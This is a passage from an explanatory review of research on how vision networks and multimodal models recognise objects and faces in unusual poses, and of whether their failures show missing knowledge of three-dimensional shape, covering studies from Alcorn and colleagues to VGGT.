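The network's 83% accuracy on ordinary views of the same models suggests that it failed because of the unusual poses rather than the artificial pictures. However, ordinary views do not show every part of a model, and a designer may have given the underside of a bus less realistic detail than its sides.

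Alcorn and colleagues therefore compared renders with photographs. For 56 photographs, they rendered a matching object in the same pose on the same background, and the network gave both pictures the same top label 71% of the time. They also collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered each pose. Where the photograph showed an unusual pose, the network misclassified 98.3% of the renders as well. This is weak evidence that the renders resembled the photographs, because the network failed on most random poses and would probably have failed on most of these renders anyway. Where the photograph showed an ordinary pose, the network labelled about 45% of the renders correctly, so the renders were sometimes easier to classify than the photographs.

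Alcorn and colleagues also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles and found frames that the network misclassified, so real photographs of unusual poses can cause errors. They chose these examples because the network got them wrong, so the examples don't show how often it fails.

### Thirty-eight networks on the same objects

In their 2022 comparison of 38 networks, Abbas and Deny used a more controlled set of poses. They kept each of 17 objects in the centre of the picture at a fixed distance and rotated it around one axis at a time. They rendered it against two suitable scenes, such as a road for a jeep, and against plain grey. They counted a pose as upright if it was within 10 degrees of the normal position and as unusual otherwise. They left out rotations that gave only ordinary views, such as yaw for a truck.

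Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points between upright and unusual poses, with falls ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. These averages include poses only 11 degrees from upright, so they understate the effect of large turns. Every network did worst at around 90 degrees.

Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million pictures, had the smallest fall in accuracy. The SWAG models trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures but did not beat it. Abbas and Deny point to a difference in augmentation, since Noisy Student's training included rotated and slanted copies of pictures, while SWAG's used only cropping and mirroring. Size also mattered, as a smaller version of Noisy Student, with 66 million parameters instead of 480 million, trained on the same pictures but did no better than many networks trained on far fewer. Because the networks differ in several ways, it is not possible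 to tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

It made little difference whether a network learned from human labels or unlabelled pictures, or whether it was a convolutional network or a transformer. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, also lost accuracy. It matches a picture to the written description that fits best, so Abbas and Deny tried including the pose in the descriptions, as in "an upside-down forklift", but this helped only slightly.

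Some of Noisy Student's errors were understandable. It labelled a hammerhead shark as another kind of shark when the head was out of view, and a person would probably make the same mistake. But it also labelled a tank turned by 90 degrees as a shield, and a cannon as a harp.

Most networks were less accurate on unusual poses when plain grey replaced the natural scene, so the grey background in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment may have added to Inception-v3's errors. The best networks, however, did better with the grey background and did worse when a rotated object stood in an upright scene.

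Combining several changes also lowered accuracy much more than any one of them. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects around all three axes and shrank them as well, accuracy was between 24.5 and 78.2 percentage points lower than for upright objects at normal size. For most networks, the chance of being right under both changes was close to the product of the chances of being right under each. A network that is right 80% of the time on small objects and 70% on rotated ones should therefore be right about 56% of the time on small, rotated ones. Alcorn and colleagues varied the angles, position and distance together, so the losses from each would have compounded.

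Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on about 10,000 pictures of real objects from CO3D, a set of videos that people filmed while walking around common objects such as benches, toasters and bicycles. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. This is the study's best evidence about everyday changes of viewpoint, and it is much less alarming than the results on rendered images. However, CO3D, unlike the benchmark ObjectNet, was not designed to include odd positions, and a person walking around a bench never sees it from below or upside down.

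### Training on more viewpoints

The obvious remedy is to add the difficult poses to the training pictures. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet, using 1,300 misclassified renders of each of their 30 objects. They tested the retrained network on new random poses of those objects and of seven others from the same categories, such as a different model of a vehicle it had trained on.

| Share of random poses misclassified | Before retraining | After retraining |
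|---|---|---|
| The 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven other objects of the same kinds | 99.81% | 89.2% |

AlexNet learned to recognise the 30 objects but not their categories. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that it could tell the renders from ordinary photographs by their grey background, and then tell the objects apart by features such as colour, without learning anything useful about shape. With only one model per category, training did little to teach it what different school buses have in common when upside down. The result shows only that a few renders are not enough. Alcorn and colleagues expected many more models to help, but no large public collection of sufficient quality existed at the time.

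In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network can recognise an object from a viewpoint it has seen only for other categories. For example, a network might see Ford Thunderbirds only from the front and Mitsubishi Lancers only from the side, then have to recognise a Thunderbird from the side. They arranged their pictures in a grid with one row for each category and one column for each viewpoint, so every cell was a combination such as "Thunderbird, side". One grid had five car models in five ranges of viewpoint, rendered in realistic street scenes. Another used photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six categories and from six directions.

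The researchers arranged combinations of category and viewpoint in a grid, kept one cell in each row and column for testing, and trained networks on varying numbers of the others. The total number of training pictures stayed the same, so a network that saw more combinations saw fewer pictures of each. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint.

Training the networks on more combinations substantially improved their performance on combinations absent from training. It slightly lowered their performance on new pictures of the combinations they were trained on, because the training images in each category were more varied. Developers who test only on familiar combinations would therefore see only the drop.

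Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did far better on unseen combinations of category and viewpoint than a single network whose layers served both tasks. Doubling the width of the shared network did not close the gap. This held for five convolutional designs.

Madan and colleagues link the improvement to specialised units inside the networks, meaning units that respond strongly to one category from every viewpoint, or to one viewpoint whatever the category. For a category unit, they measured selectivity and invariance as

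S = (a − b) / (a + b) and I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response).

Here a is the unit's average response to its preferred category, and b is its average response to the other categories. The highest and lowest responses are those to the preferred category across viewpoints, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unit's specialisation score is √(S × I).

Suppose one unit responds to Thunderbirds with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from three viewpoints and to other cars with 0.2 on average. Its selectivity is 0.6, its invariance is 0.8 and its score is 0.69. Another unit responds to Thunderbirds with 0.9 from the front but only 0.1 and 0.2 from the other two viewpoints, and to other cars with 0.1. Its selectivity is also 0.6, but because it responds strongly only to the front of the Thunderbird, its invariance is 0.2 and its score falls to 0.35. The typical score rose with training on more combinations, and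 it was higher in separate networks. Performance rose with the score, so specialisation may well be the mechanism, but the experiment did not test this by changing specialisation alone.

The main results combine accuracy on category and viewpoint into one number, and accuracy on either task alone did not always rise with each added combination. More importantly, the networks had seen every viewpoint in training with at least one category. A school bus on its roof is harder if the training pictures contain hardly any vehicles on their roofs. The study supports photographing different categories from different sides, but it does not show that a network can recognize objects from a viewpoint missing from its training data.

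### People with limited viewing time

Unlike these experiments, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and networks on the same pictures. It compared 24 people with five vision networks and seven models that combine vision with language. The 147 pictures were renderings of 51 objects in upright and unusual poses, without a background. For each picture, the person or model chose between two names, so guessing would score 50%.

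Half the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A flickering noise pattern followed immediately to interrupt further processing. Everyone then repeated the test with no time limit and took two seconds per picture on average.

| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
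| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With enough time, people recognised objects in unusual poses as well as upright ones. When they saw the pictures for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the vision networks. The test without a time limit was also easier because the two names were visible from the start and people had already glimpsed the same pictures. Ollikka and colleagues consider the effect of the earlier glimpse negligible. Separate groups of people did the 40 and 150 millisecond tests, so an earlier glimpse cannot explain the difference between those results.

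The scores overstate how many pictures the networks recognise, because a guess between two options is right half the time. If a network recognises a share k of the pictures and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 67.1% then corresponds to recognising only 34% of the pictures. Claude 3 Opus could fall below 50% because an answer that matched neither name counted as wrong.

The selection of pictures disadvantaged the networks more than people. Ollikka and colleagues selected the pictures using another network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had misclassified nearly half of the unusual poses they chose. For those poses, they used its mistaken label as the wrong option. The five vision networks averaged 54.2% on these poses and 80.0% on the ones that EfficientNet had recognised. People with unlimited time scored close to 100% on both, so the selection exaggerated the gap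 between networks and people but did not create it. The same five networks scored between 91% and 100% on renders within 10 degrees of upright, so the artificial look of the objects was not the main cause of the gap either.

### Gemini and the pattern of errors

Both versions of Gemini 1.5 were exceptions, nearly matching people with unlimited time. Their scores fell by less than 5 points on the poses that EfficientNet had got wrong, compared with 18 for GPT-4o and 32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ollikka and colleagues could not determine why, because Google has published little about how it trained the model. Gemini may have seen more rotated objects in training, or it may have compared each of the two names with the picture. The computer models of the objects were also available online, so its training data may have included some of them. On the harder poses, rewording the question lowered Gemini's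 score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

People at 40 milliseconds and the vision networks had similar scores, but they failed on different pictures. To measure this, Ollikka and colleagues compared how often two observers were both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If both are right 70% of the time, chance alone gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% agreement. Their measure, called error consistency, is

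(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement of 79% would therefore give (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. By this measure, the networks' errors were significantly more similar to one another's than to people's. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap for blurred, low-contrast and otherwise distorted pictures, where no model's pattern of errors was as similar to people's as people's patterns were to one another's.

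All five vision networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognized it even when shown the picture for only 40 milliseconds. The networks correctly identified a jellyfish that most people labeled a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. They base this on inspecting individual pictures, and acknowledge that a proper test would require varying surface texture and structure separately.

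The effect of viewing time suggests that people do extra processing on difficult pictures. Ollikka and colleagues propose that the brain gathers more evidence or passes signals back through its visual areas, as Tang and colleagues proposed for partly hidden objects. Longer viewing does not help a feed-forward network. But the experiment measured only when people succeeded, so it does not show what they did in the extra time.

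### Multimodal models of 2025 and 2026

The models in that comparison are now old. A limited search in October 2026 found no test of how well multimodal models from 2025 or 2026 name objects seen from unusual viewpoints. Niu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and o3 only on in-plane rotation.

The closest recent work is *Rotated, but How Far?*, which tests 12 models, including GPT-5.4, on how far an object has turned around its vertical axis. It uses 73 products on a turntable, with a view every 5 degrees. In 97.9% of cases, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether an object had turned. It correctly classified the turn as small, medium or large 53.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. When it had to pick the view that a described turn would produce, it was right 37.5% of the time, which is little better than guessing, compared with 87.2% for people.

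When asked for an exact angle of rotation, three open models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees more than 90% of the time, even when they received no picture. However, a linear classifier trained on their internal activations judged the rough size of a rotation better than the models did. The researchers then trained a small decoder to read rotation from the activations and gave its estimates to the models as text, which raised their average score over eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

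These results do not show whether the models would recognise the products. A model could recognise a chair without being able to estimate how far it has turned, because recognition requires invariance to rotation, whereas judging the angle requires equivariance. The turntable also kept every product upright, so the test did not include the poses on which earlier classifiers performed worst.

Gemini 1.5's score of 97.7% is a good reason not to assume that newer models share the weakness of the 2018 classifiers. It is weaker evidence that the problem is solved, because the model chose between only two names and may have seen the objects before. A stricter test would use newly made objects and have the model name them without options.

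## Whether the failures show missing knowledge of three-dimensional shape

Someone who knows the shape of a teapot can work out roughly how it looks from behind or from above. People often argue that a system that knew an object's three-dimensional shape could predict its other views, so recognition networks, which make many more errors on those views, must lack that knowledge.

The errors alone do not show that the networks lack knowledge of three-dimensional shape. Many classifiers lose accuracy on rotated photographs, yet predicting how a photograph looks after a quarter turn requires no knowledge of depth, because the pixels only move. Missing knowledge of depth cannot explain those errors, so it may not explain all the errors on objects turned in depth either. A network could also compute accurate depth information in its middle layers and then not use it when choosing a label.

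"Knowledge of shape" can mean at least three things. A network's activations, the numbers its layers compute, may contain information about shape that another program can read. The network may also use that information to recognise objects, so that removing it would change the network's answers. Finally, the information may carry over to new objects, so that a network given one picture of an unfamiliar chair can recognise that chair from another side. The argument from failure is mainly about the third sense, but many experiments test only the first.

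### How far stored views can go

The main rival explanation is that networks store views. During training, a network may learn what a bus looks like from each of many angles, then fail at angles missing from its training pictures. This fits the results from the AlexNet that Alcorn and colleagues retrained, which learned to recognise 30 objects from almost any angle but still failed on other similar objects.

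Stored views can support more than the views themselves. The earlier formula for a turned head, x cos(yaw) + z sin(yaw), shows how. Suppose a system has stored the positions of several points in a frontal view and in a view at 45 degrees. The frontal position is x, and the position at 45 degrees is 0.707x + 0.707z. The profile position is z, which the system can calculate as

1.414 × (position at 45 degrees) − (frontal position).

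The table applies this to the invented head from the section on turned faces, in millimetres.

| Point | Frontal | 45° | Calculated profile | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near eye | −30 | 28.3 | 70 | 70 |
| Nose tip | 0 | 70.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Near ear | −75 | −53.0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation does not involve measuring depth, although the two stored views together determine it. Shimon Ullman and Ronen Basri proved in 1991 that, more generally, new views of a rigid object are weighted sums of a few stored views if the camera is far away. A system with enough stored views can therefore predict other views without an explicit model of the object, so success at new angles does not prove that the system has one.

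The method requires each point to be visible in the stored views and correctly matched between them. If the system matches an eye in the frontal view with the nose tip in the 45-degree view, the calculated position is meaningless. Matching points across views is therefore a good test of whether a network has the information it would need to predict new views.

### View dependence in people

Psychologists debated the same two explanations for human vision. Irving Biederman proposed in 1987 that people describe an object as an arrangement of simple solid parts, such as cylinders and blocks. A mug and a bucket both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, but the handle is at the side of the mug and the top of the bucket. The description is the same from every angle that shows the same parts, so viewpoint should have little effect on recognition until a part disappears from view.

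Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman found a different pattern in 1992, using unfamiliar computer-generated objects resembling bent wire. People learned each object from two narrow ranges of viewpoint. They later recognised it best from angles between those ranges, less well from angles beyond them, and worst when it turned around a different axis. If they had formed a complete internal model of the object, they would have recognised it equally well from all these angles. Michael Tarr's experiments also supported the idea that people store particular views. After people practised recognising shapes in several orientations, their response time for a new orientation depended on how far it was from the nearest practised one.

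The two theories may describe different tasks. A list of parts is enough to tell a mug from a bucket, but it is little help in telling apart two bent wires, which have the same parts at slightly different angles. Telling faces apart is more like telling the wires apart.

A delay in recognizing a rotated object does not always mean that the viewer lacks information about its shape. Pierre Jolicoeur reported in 1985 that people take longer to name a drawing of a familiar object the further it is turned from upright, at least over much of the range, and that practice shortens the delay. He turned the drawings only in the picture plane, which left the object's depth unchanged.

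The best-known evidence that people build three-dimensional models comes from Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler's experiments of the early 1970s. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. People looked at two pictures of figures made of cubes and decided whether they showed the same figure or mirror images. Response time rose in proportion to the angle between the figures, as if people were turning one of them in their minds at about 60 degrees per second. Turning a figure in depth took no longer than turning it within the picture plane, which is hard to explain if people were manipulating flat pictures.

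Khazoum and colleagues repeated the task in virtual reality with 19 people, four of whom they excluded for atypical behaviour. In one version, participants could turn one figure with a thumbstick, but the figure disappeared while it moved. They made only 1.05 turns per trial on average and usually stopped within 45 degrees of alignment before answering. The researchers conclude that mental rotation can proceed in large jumps and that people compare rough descriptions of the figures instead of exact images.

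How well people recognise faces from new angles depends partly on familiarity. They can recognise family members from almost any side, but find a stranger's face much harder to match across views. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) note in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* that researchers still disagree about how well people recognise unfamiliar faces regardless of viewpoint.

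People also lose speed or accuracy at new angles, so such a loss does not prove that a system has no knowledge of shape. With unlimited time, people still recognised almost every object in the unusual poses that Ollikka and colleagues tested. To argue more carefully that networks lack this knowledge, researchers would have to look inside the networks and show that they lack information that people have.

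### Viewpoint in face embeddings

Matthew Hill and colleagues tested a trained face network in *Deep convolutional neural networks in the face of caricature* (2019), using pictures of heads under controlled viewpoints and lighting. The embeddings formed a cluster for each person, and within each cluster they were organised by lighting and viewpoint. The network had kept this information while learning to identify people, whereas a perfect face embedding would be the same for every photograph of a person. This is possible because an embedding with hundreds of numbers has room for small, regular differences within each cluster.

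A program can detect which way a head is facing without knowing the head's shape. For example, it could judge from the outline of the face that a head has turned by 60 degrees without estimating how far the nose projects. Hill and colleagues showed that viewpoint can be read from face embeddings, but their result does not establish whether the network uses viewpoint to compare faces or whether it could predict a stranger's profile.

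### Reading depth from general vision models

Researchers have tested more directly for knowledge of surface shape in general vision models, which developers train on large picture collections and then reuse for many tasks. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), El Banani, Raj and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and trained a small network, called a probe, on its activations. One probe estimated the depth of each pixel, and another estimated the direction the surface faced.

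The table gives results for three models. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled pictures, Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. A depth estimate counts as correct if it differs from the true value by a factor of less than 1.25, and a surface direction counts as correct if it is within 11.25 degrees of the true direction. For single objects, the depth scale runs from the object's nearest point to its furthest.

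| Share of pixels estimated correctly | Depth in rooms | Depth on objects | Surface direction on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (base size) | 93.4% | 68.8% | 47.6% |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.6% | 51.9% | 40.3% |
| CLIP (base size) | 52.1% | 25.0% | 17.0% |

A probe predicted depth well from DINOv2's activations, although the model was trained without depth measurements. The same kind of probe did badly with CLIP, so much of the difference must come from the models' activations, even though a probe trained on examples might in principle learn to work out depth by itself from almost any representation of an image. With CLIP, the probe seemed to rely on rules of thumb, such as treating floor pixels as close to the camera.

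These tests cover only the surfaces visible in one picture. A model could describe the front of a teapot perfectly and still have no information linking that view to a picture of the back.

### Matching points across views

El Banani and colleagues also tested whether models produce similar activations for the same point on an object seen from different sides. They took two photographs of one object in different surroundings. Without training the models further, they matched each small region in the first photograph to the region in the second with the most similar activations. They then kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches and measured how far apart the matched points were on the real object.

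The table gives the share of matches that were close enough to count as correct, grouped by the change in viewpoint. Each model's figures come from the layer that did best on average. DeiT III is a vision transformer trained to classify pictures.

| | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.6% | 69.3% | 45.9% | 32.0% |
| DeiT III | 91.5% | 62.8% | 34.3% | 22.0% |
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2% | 58.9% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
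| CLIP | 42.3% | 26.2% | 16.2% | 10.7% |

Some of the decline is unavoidable because the two photographs share less visible surface at large angles, so fewer regions have a correct match. But this affects every model equally, so it doesn't explain why the models declined at very different rates. Stable Diffusion matched points as well as DINOv2 up to 30 degrees, but only about a third as well beyond 90 degrees.

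When the viewpoint on a chair changed a lot, Stable Diffusion still matched legs with legs and seat corners with seat corners, but often chose the wrong leg or corner. It seemed to identify each part by its type and its position in the picture, as in "the leg on the right", which fails when the chair turns and a different leg is on the right. El Banani and colleagues suspect a link to a known fault in systems that use image generators to build three-dimensional models, which sometimes produce animals with several faces.

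Matching also failed on some pictures of objects rotated only within the picture plane, so poor matches do not always result from missing information about depth. Models that estimated depth well also tended to estimate surface direction well, but their depth accuracy was a much weaker predictor of how well they matched across large changes of view. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned separate descriptions for different views, an idea similar to Jan Koenderink and Andrea van Doorn's theory of human shape perception. El Banani's group also considers a simpler explanation, that the models are just very good at describing flat images.

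The general ordering holds for later models. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether models could find the parts of an object from new viewpoints. DINOv3 did best overall, followed by DINOv2 and the original DINO. SigLIP2, which learned from captions, did substantially worse.

### Whether networks use shape to recognise objects

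A probe can find information that has no influence on a network's answers. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can build pictures in which only shape distinguishes the right answer, or interfere with the network and see whether its answers change. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) did both in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, but they tested the arrangement of parts in a flat picture, not depth.

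Each pair of generated pictures uses the same 16 square pieces in two arrangements. The pieces might form a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it recognises both, so recognising the texture of the pieces is not enough. Random guessing among the nine categories would get both pictures right in about 1% of the pairs.

Two transformers of the same size had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 75.0%. The first, trained on labelled pictures, recognised both animals or objects in 23.6% of the pairs, while the second, a version of SigLIP trained on captions, did so in 77.8%. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a network relies on the arrangement of parts.

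Doshi and colleagues then restricted attention in DINOv2, which had scored 61.1% unaltered. The score fell sharply when patches in the middle layers could exchange information only with close neighbours, but hardly changed when they could exchange it only with distant patches. This shows that DINOv2 uses long-range relations between parts to recognise these pictures.

A model can be good at using the arrangement of parts in a picture and still contain little information about depth, so this skill should not count as evidence of knowledge about the solid object. SigLIP did very well on the rearranged pictures, but in El Banani and colleagues' tests, a SigLIP model of the same size was among the weaker ones for both depth and matching across views. It correctly matched only about 41% of points even when the view changed by no more than 30 degrees.

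### People and models on unfamiliar objects

Recognising a new object from a new side requires information that carries over from other objects. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called MOCHI, described in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (2024). In a typical task, a person or model sees three pictures, two of one object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and has to pick the odd one out. The benchmark has more than 2,000 sets of pictures, which show chairs and other everyday things as well as abstract shapes with no name. More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials. They outperformed all the models by a wide margin and spent more time on the harder sets.

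Two years later, a network matched people on this kind of task. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT, a 2025 transformer that takes several pictures of a scene at once. In training, it learned to predict the camera position for each picture and the depth of each pixel. Its designers did not build geometric rules into the architecture.

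Bonnen and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%. On this scale, VGGT reached 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The large version of DINOv2 reached 28.5%. In a task with three pictures, where guessing is right a third of the time, 78.9% corresponds to about 86% correct answers and 28.5% to about 52%.

VGGT had no training in picking the odd one out, so the researchers used a by-product of its depth estimates. For each pixel, it outputs an estimate and a confidence c in that estimate. Apart from a term that compares neighbouring pixels, the training loss for a pixel with depth error e is

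c·e − α log c,

where α is a fixed number. High confidence makes errors expensive, while the second part penalises low confidence. The loss is lowest when c = α/e, so training teaches the network to halve its confidence when it should expect twice the error. Two pictures of one object help VGGT to work out the depth of both, whereas pictures of different objects do not fit together. The researchers gave it the pictures in pairs and chose as the odd one out the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence.

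Suppose the confidence is 8 for pictures 1 and 2, 5 for pictures 1 and 3, and 4 for pictures 2 and 3. The averages are then 6.5 for picture 1, 6 for picture 2 and 4.5 for picture 3, so picture 3 is the odd one out.

Trials that were difficult for VGGT also tended to be difficult for people. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by how clearly VGGT's confidence separated the matching pair from the others. People were right 63.0% of the time in the least clear group and 92.5% in the clearest. They also took about a second longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its last layers than on those it solved early, but the correlation between layer and response time was weak, at 0.16, after controlling for confidence. The researchers acknowledge that the link may reflect shared difficulty rather than a shared method, since people move their eyes between the pictures and VGGT processes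 them in one pass.

### What the comparison with VGGT establishes

VGGT uses the large DINOv2 as its first stage, so DINOv2's output contains enough information for the later layers to work with. The difference in scores comes from how those layers combine the pictures, which they learned from photographs of the same scenes taken from different positions.

The comparison exaggerates how much the two models differ in the information they hold. DINOv2 processed each picture separately, and the researchers measured similarity with a single cosine, which also reflects colour, lighting and camera angle. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes the same point: embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 capture more than shape, so their similarity may not reflect similarity of shape. In that study, the embeddings matched shapes far less accurately than people did, while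 a network trained specifically to describe shape did much better than the embeddings.

Training on several views was not enough by itself either. Bonnen and colleagues also tested DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, three models related to VGGT, but only VGGT reached the human level. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a probe read surface directions in a shared coordinate system more accurately from features computed across several views than from the features of single-view methods.

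VGGT's success shows that a neural network can learn transferable information about solid shape without built-in geometry or training on the particular objects. But VGGT received far more spatial information in training than an ordinary classifier does, including depth measurements and camera positions. It also does not name objects or identify people, and Bonnen and colleagues did not test whether a classifier built on it would recognise a bus on its roof.

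### Information that VGGT does not use

VGGT's knowledge of geometry has clear limits. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) tested it on 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs, including aerial and ground views of the same place. People had marked matching points in each pair. If VGGT's estimated camera positions are right, the match for a point in one picture must lie on a particular line in the other. A failure meant that the median distance from that line was more than 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture's width. VGGT failed on 34.9% of the pairs. On two easier collections, which used different definitions of failure, it failed on 1.7% and 7.7%.

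VGGT's confidence was high for some failures. For an aerial and a ground view of one gate, the points were 141 pixels from their lines, yet its confidence was higher than it was for 74% of the pairs.

Srinivasan and Nordström then trained a linear probe to predict failures from VGGT's activations. On types of scene absent from its training data, the probe's area under the curve was 93.5%, compared with 79.7% for VGGT's own confidence and 50% for guessing. The layers that process each picture separately contained little of the information that predicted failures. This information appeared abruptly midway through the layers that combine the two pictures.

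The probe could distinguish good camera estimates from bad ones using VGGT's activations, but VGGT's output did not correct the bad ones, so the network did not fully use the information it contained. Depth information that a probe finds in a classifier might likewise have no effect on the classifier's labels. When a network fails on a new view, its activations may still contain the information needed to succeed.

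### Face networks that estimate shape and lighting

Some psychologists think that people recognise faces by inverse graphics. A graphics program calculates a picture from a head's shape, skin, pose and lighting. Inverse graphics means inferring from a picture what could have produced it. A system that did this well would estimate the same head shape whichever way the head was turned.

In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing* (2020), İlker Yıldırım and colleagues built a network of this kind, which estimates the inputs of a face graphics program in a single pass. They found that it predicted both people's judgments and recordings from monkeys' face-processing brain areas better than the computer vision models they compared it with. It also reproduced the hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face.

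Guo and colleagues tested the idea against more alternatives in May 2026. They trained six VGG-16 networks. One learned inverse graphics from about 3.3 million computer-generated faces. For each picture, it estimated 508 numbers, 199 for the head's shape and the rest for the skin, expression, pose and light. Two networks learned to identify people, one from photographs and one from generated faces. Two learned to compress and reconstruct faces, and the last learned the object categories of ImageNet.

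The researchers asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, and compared these rankings with each network's. The networks often made similar predictions for randomly chosen faces, so the researchers also generated pairs on which the networks disagreed strongly.

Across all the tests, the inverse-graphics network, the network trained to identify people in photographs and the network trained on objects did about equally well, and better than the others. The inverse-graphics network was among the best with computer-generated faces turned to different angles, where the network trained to identify people did less well. With realistic faces, the network trained to identify people did best. No network predicted people's judgments as well as the consistency of those judgments would allow.

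The results with turned faces favour the view that people separate a face's shape from its pose, but the evidence is limited. The inverse-graphics network may have had an advantage because it was trained on the same type of generated face used in that test. A network that learned to reconstruct real photographs did about as well on the test, although it was not trained to estimate shape. People in the study also judged how different two faces looked rather than whether they belonged to the same person, so the results provide little evidence about errors in recognition systems.

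### A network that turns objects internally

Khazoum and colleagues built a model to do the task with figures made of cubes. Its first network converts a picture into a three-dimensional grid of numbers. The researchers trained it on pairs of pictures showing the same figure from views a known angle apart. The network had to draw the second picture from the first picture's grid after the grid was rotated by that angle. This training makes the grid equivariant to rotation in depth, which a flat photograph cannot be.

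A second network converts the grid into a list of steps from each cube to the next, such as "right, right, up". The third network compares the lists for the two figures and outputs "same", "mirror image", or a rotation of 90 or 180 degrees. If it outputs a rotation, the model rotates the grid and compares again.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on new figures |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 96.1% |
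| Ordinary networks that compare the two pictures | about 50%, the level of guessing |
| Without the network that describes the figure | 38.5% |
| Without the turning step | 97.0% |

People were right 91.1% of the time when they could not turn the figures themselves. (The version without descriptions scored below guessing because a trial counted as a failure if the model did not answer within six turns.)

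The ordinary networks are the most relevant to the argument from failure. They were almost perfect on the figures they had trained on, and they handled new figures rotated within the picture plane, but not new figures rotated in depth. They had learned how particular figures look from many sides, but this did not carry over to new figures rotated in depth. This is good evidence that they lacked transferable knowledge of shape. It is also exactly what storing views predicts, so the two explanations describe the same failure here.

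Different training can improve a network's performance. In the 2021 experiments with computer-generated objects, tolerance of viewpoint changes partly carried over to new categories. Those objects differed from one another much more than a cube figure differs from its mirror image, so rough features may have been enough to tell them apart.

The complete model succeeded on a narrow range of images. Every figure had ten cubes, the camera stayed at one height, and the figures turned only around a vertical axis. The version without the turning step did slightly better than the complete model, so the task does not require mental rotation once a network has a good description of the figure. Turning helped when the researchers reduced the last network to a single layer. That model scored 96.1% with turning and 86.2% without it.

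### What the argument can still support

The experiments do not support the assumption, made in the argument from failure, that a system either has knowledge of shape or lacks it. The depth of visible surfaces can be read from DINOv2 but barely from CLIP, though both are large general-purpose models. DINOv2 still loses track of points as an object turns, so its information about one view does not amount to knowledge of the whole object. VGGT can match unfamiliar objects across views about as well as people can, so it has information that carries over to new objects, but none of these studies used it to name them.

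The least tested question is whether recognition networks use information about depth. Doshi and colleagues' intervention concerned how parts are arranged in a flat picture. A comparable test for depth would identify the activations that carry depth information, remove that information and measure whether recognition from new angles gets worse.

The question remains open for commercial face recognition. The networks' large improvement on profile faces could come from storing more views, estimating the shape of the head, or both, and NIST's error rates don't show which.

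## How benchmarks measure these gaps and what they miss

A benchmark is a fixed set of test pictures with known answers and a scoring rule. The choice of pictures largely determines which failures can affect the score. If only five pictures in a thousand are profiles, a network can fail on every profile and still score above 99%.

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) distinguishes tests that developers run on public collections from tests that NIST runs on algorithms developers submit. Most research papers report results only on public collections. Developers can study the pictures in these collections while they design a network, but they can't study NIST's pictures, which NIST keeps secret.

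### Labeled Faces in the Wild

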